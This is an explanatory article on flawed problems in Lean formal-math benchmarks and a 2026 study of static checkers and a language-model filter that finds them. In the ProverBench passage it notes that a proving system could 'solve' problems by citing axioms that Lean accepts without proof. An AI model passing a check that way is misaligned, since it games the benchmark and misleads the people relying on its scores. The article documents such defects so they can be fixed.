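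One problem in the FormalMath benchmark shows how a problem and its formal version can differ. The task is to prove that every number of the form *a*² + 1 also has the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. This is true, because *b*² − 4*b* + 5 = (*b* − 2)² + 1, so *b* = *a* + 2 always works. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, where Lean gives 0 for any subtraction that would go below 0. For *b* = 1, 2 or 3, *b*² − 4*b* therefore becomes 0, and the whole formula gives 5. The formula can produce 5, 10, 17 and so on, but never 2, which is *a*² + 1 for *a* = 1, so the formal statement is false and no system can prove it.

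*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) presents static checkers for such defects. When a checker finds a subtraction, for instance, it tries to prove that the result can't be negative, and issues a warning only if the proof fails. The checkers issued 4,833 warnings on 13 versions of five benchmarks. Lean verified the defect for 398 of these, for example with a counterexample.

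These counts include some defects more than once, because several versions contain the same problems. Half of the 398 verified defects also have the same cause, since 199 are warnings about axioms in ProverBench. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a system could "solve" a problem by citing one.

For some kinds of warning, a language model then looks for protection that the checker overlooked, such as a variable whose type allows only positive numbers. On ProverBench, this reduced 427 warnings to 277 and kept every confirmed defect. But in a test on 55 labelled warnings, the three best models judged only 82% to 83% correctly, with a recall of 0.81 to 0.86. If recall here means the share of real defects kept, they discarded 14% to 19% of the real defects. DeepSeek-V3 had a recall of 1.00, but its other scores suggest that it kept every warning.

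A proof can settle whether a subtraction in a Lean statement can fall below zero, but not whether a skill is malicious, which depends on intent. Intent can matter in Lean too, because an author may have wanted subtraction to stop at zero, but a verified counterexample shows that the statement is false whatever the author intended.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked models a vaguer question: whether a formal statement matches the original problem. On 92 problems, each checked for six kinds of mismatch, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its reports were correct, so a person would have to read about four reports to find one real mismatch. The 24% isn't directly comparable with the figures for the filter, because most of the 552 combinations of problem and mismatch type contained no mismatch, which lowers precision.

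These defects affect the scores of AI systems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with verified defects and gave both versions to two theorem-proving models. Neither model solved any of the original problems, but one solved three of the corrected ones and the other solved two. Other defects raise scores by making a problem easier than intended.

Lean could also make the filter safer. At present, the system discards a warning on the model's judgement alone. It could instead require the model to write a proof that, say, a denominator is never zero, and discard the warning only if Lean accepts the proof. A failed attempt would then leave the warning in the list, as in Evident, instead of hiding a defect.
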